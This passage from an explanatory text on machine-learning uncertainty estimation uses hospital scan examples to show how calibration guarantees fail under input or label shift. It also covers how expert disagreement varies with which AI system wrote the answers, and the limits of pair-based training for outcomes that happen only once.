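The guarantees are averages over inputs like those in the training data, so they can fail when the inputs change. In an earlier example, every doctor would order a cast for 95% of the scans in a group, and none would for the other 5%, which are all scans of young children. The answer "cast" has a C of 0.95, which correctly bounds the share of statistical hallucinations at 5%. If a children's hospital adopts the model and young children's scans make up 60% of the group there, 60% of the "cast" answers for that group will be statistical hallucinations. C will still be 0.95, because the model cannot distinguish the young children's scans from the others.

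This problem would show up in single labels, since the share of "cast" labels would fall from 95% to 40%. But single labels can miss a change that doesn't affect the average. Suppose the model learned at one hospital that a certain kind of blurred scan divides doctors evenly, so it gives a V of zero. At another hospital, a different scanner produces similar-looking images that doctors there can read easily. Half of those patients need a cast, and the doctors always agree on which half. The share of "cast" labels is 50% at both hospitals, but V should be 0.25 at the second.

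Fresh pairs from the new hospital would quickly reveal the change. If the scans were still ambiguous, the chance of the doctors agreeing on ten in a row would be about one in a thousand. The hospital could then use more fresh pairs to recalibrate the model, or to retrain it if the new images contain details it could learn to use.

The experts' answers may also change while the inputs stay the same. If a new guideline replaces casts with splints for some fractures, a model trained on older pairs will still predict "cast" with a C of 1. The hospital needs labels from after the change and should record when it collected each pair.

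How much experts disagree can also depend on which system wrote the answers. The psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries differed from their average by 0.92 points for GPT-5's responses and 0.76 points for Grok-4's. Jafari and colleagues conclude that reliability measured on one system's responses may not apply to another's. A developer who trains a pair predictor to grade one system's responses would therefore need new pairs after switching systems.

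### Outcomes that happen only once

An event that happens only once, such as a patient's recovery, gives the hospital only one label, however well it chooses its experts. With single labels, the hospital cannot tell whether a prediction is uncertain because the outcome depends on chance or because the model has learned too little. Ahdritz and colleagues regard this limitation as inherent to the task, so a different training method would not remove it.

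The outcomes of two patients with matching records cannot be used instead because, as explained earlier, they do not form a valid pair. Two doctors' independent forecasts of whether the patient will recover do form a valid pair, but they only show how well the model predicts doctors' forecasts. If the doctors are all too optimistic about a certain treatment, the model can learn the same bias without its uncertainty estimate reflecting it.

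For such outcomes, a hospital can still calibrate the model's probabilities on past patients and use a confidence threshold. This needs only one outcome per patient. The hospital then knows how often the model's answers will be wrong within a group, but not how many of those errors better information could prevent.

Pairs can still help with the repeatable parts of the problem. Two radiologists can read the same scan, and a laboratory can test two portions of the same blood sample. A pair predictor trained on those readings could flag a scan or sample that it cannot interpret. The flag would be a reason to distrust a forecast based on that interpretation, but it would not measure the uncertainty of the forecast itself.
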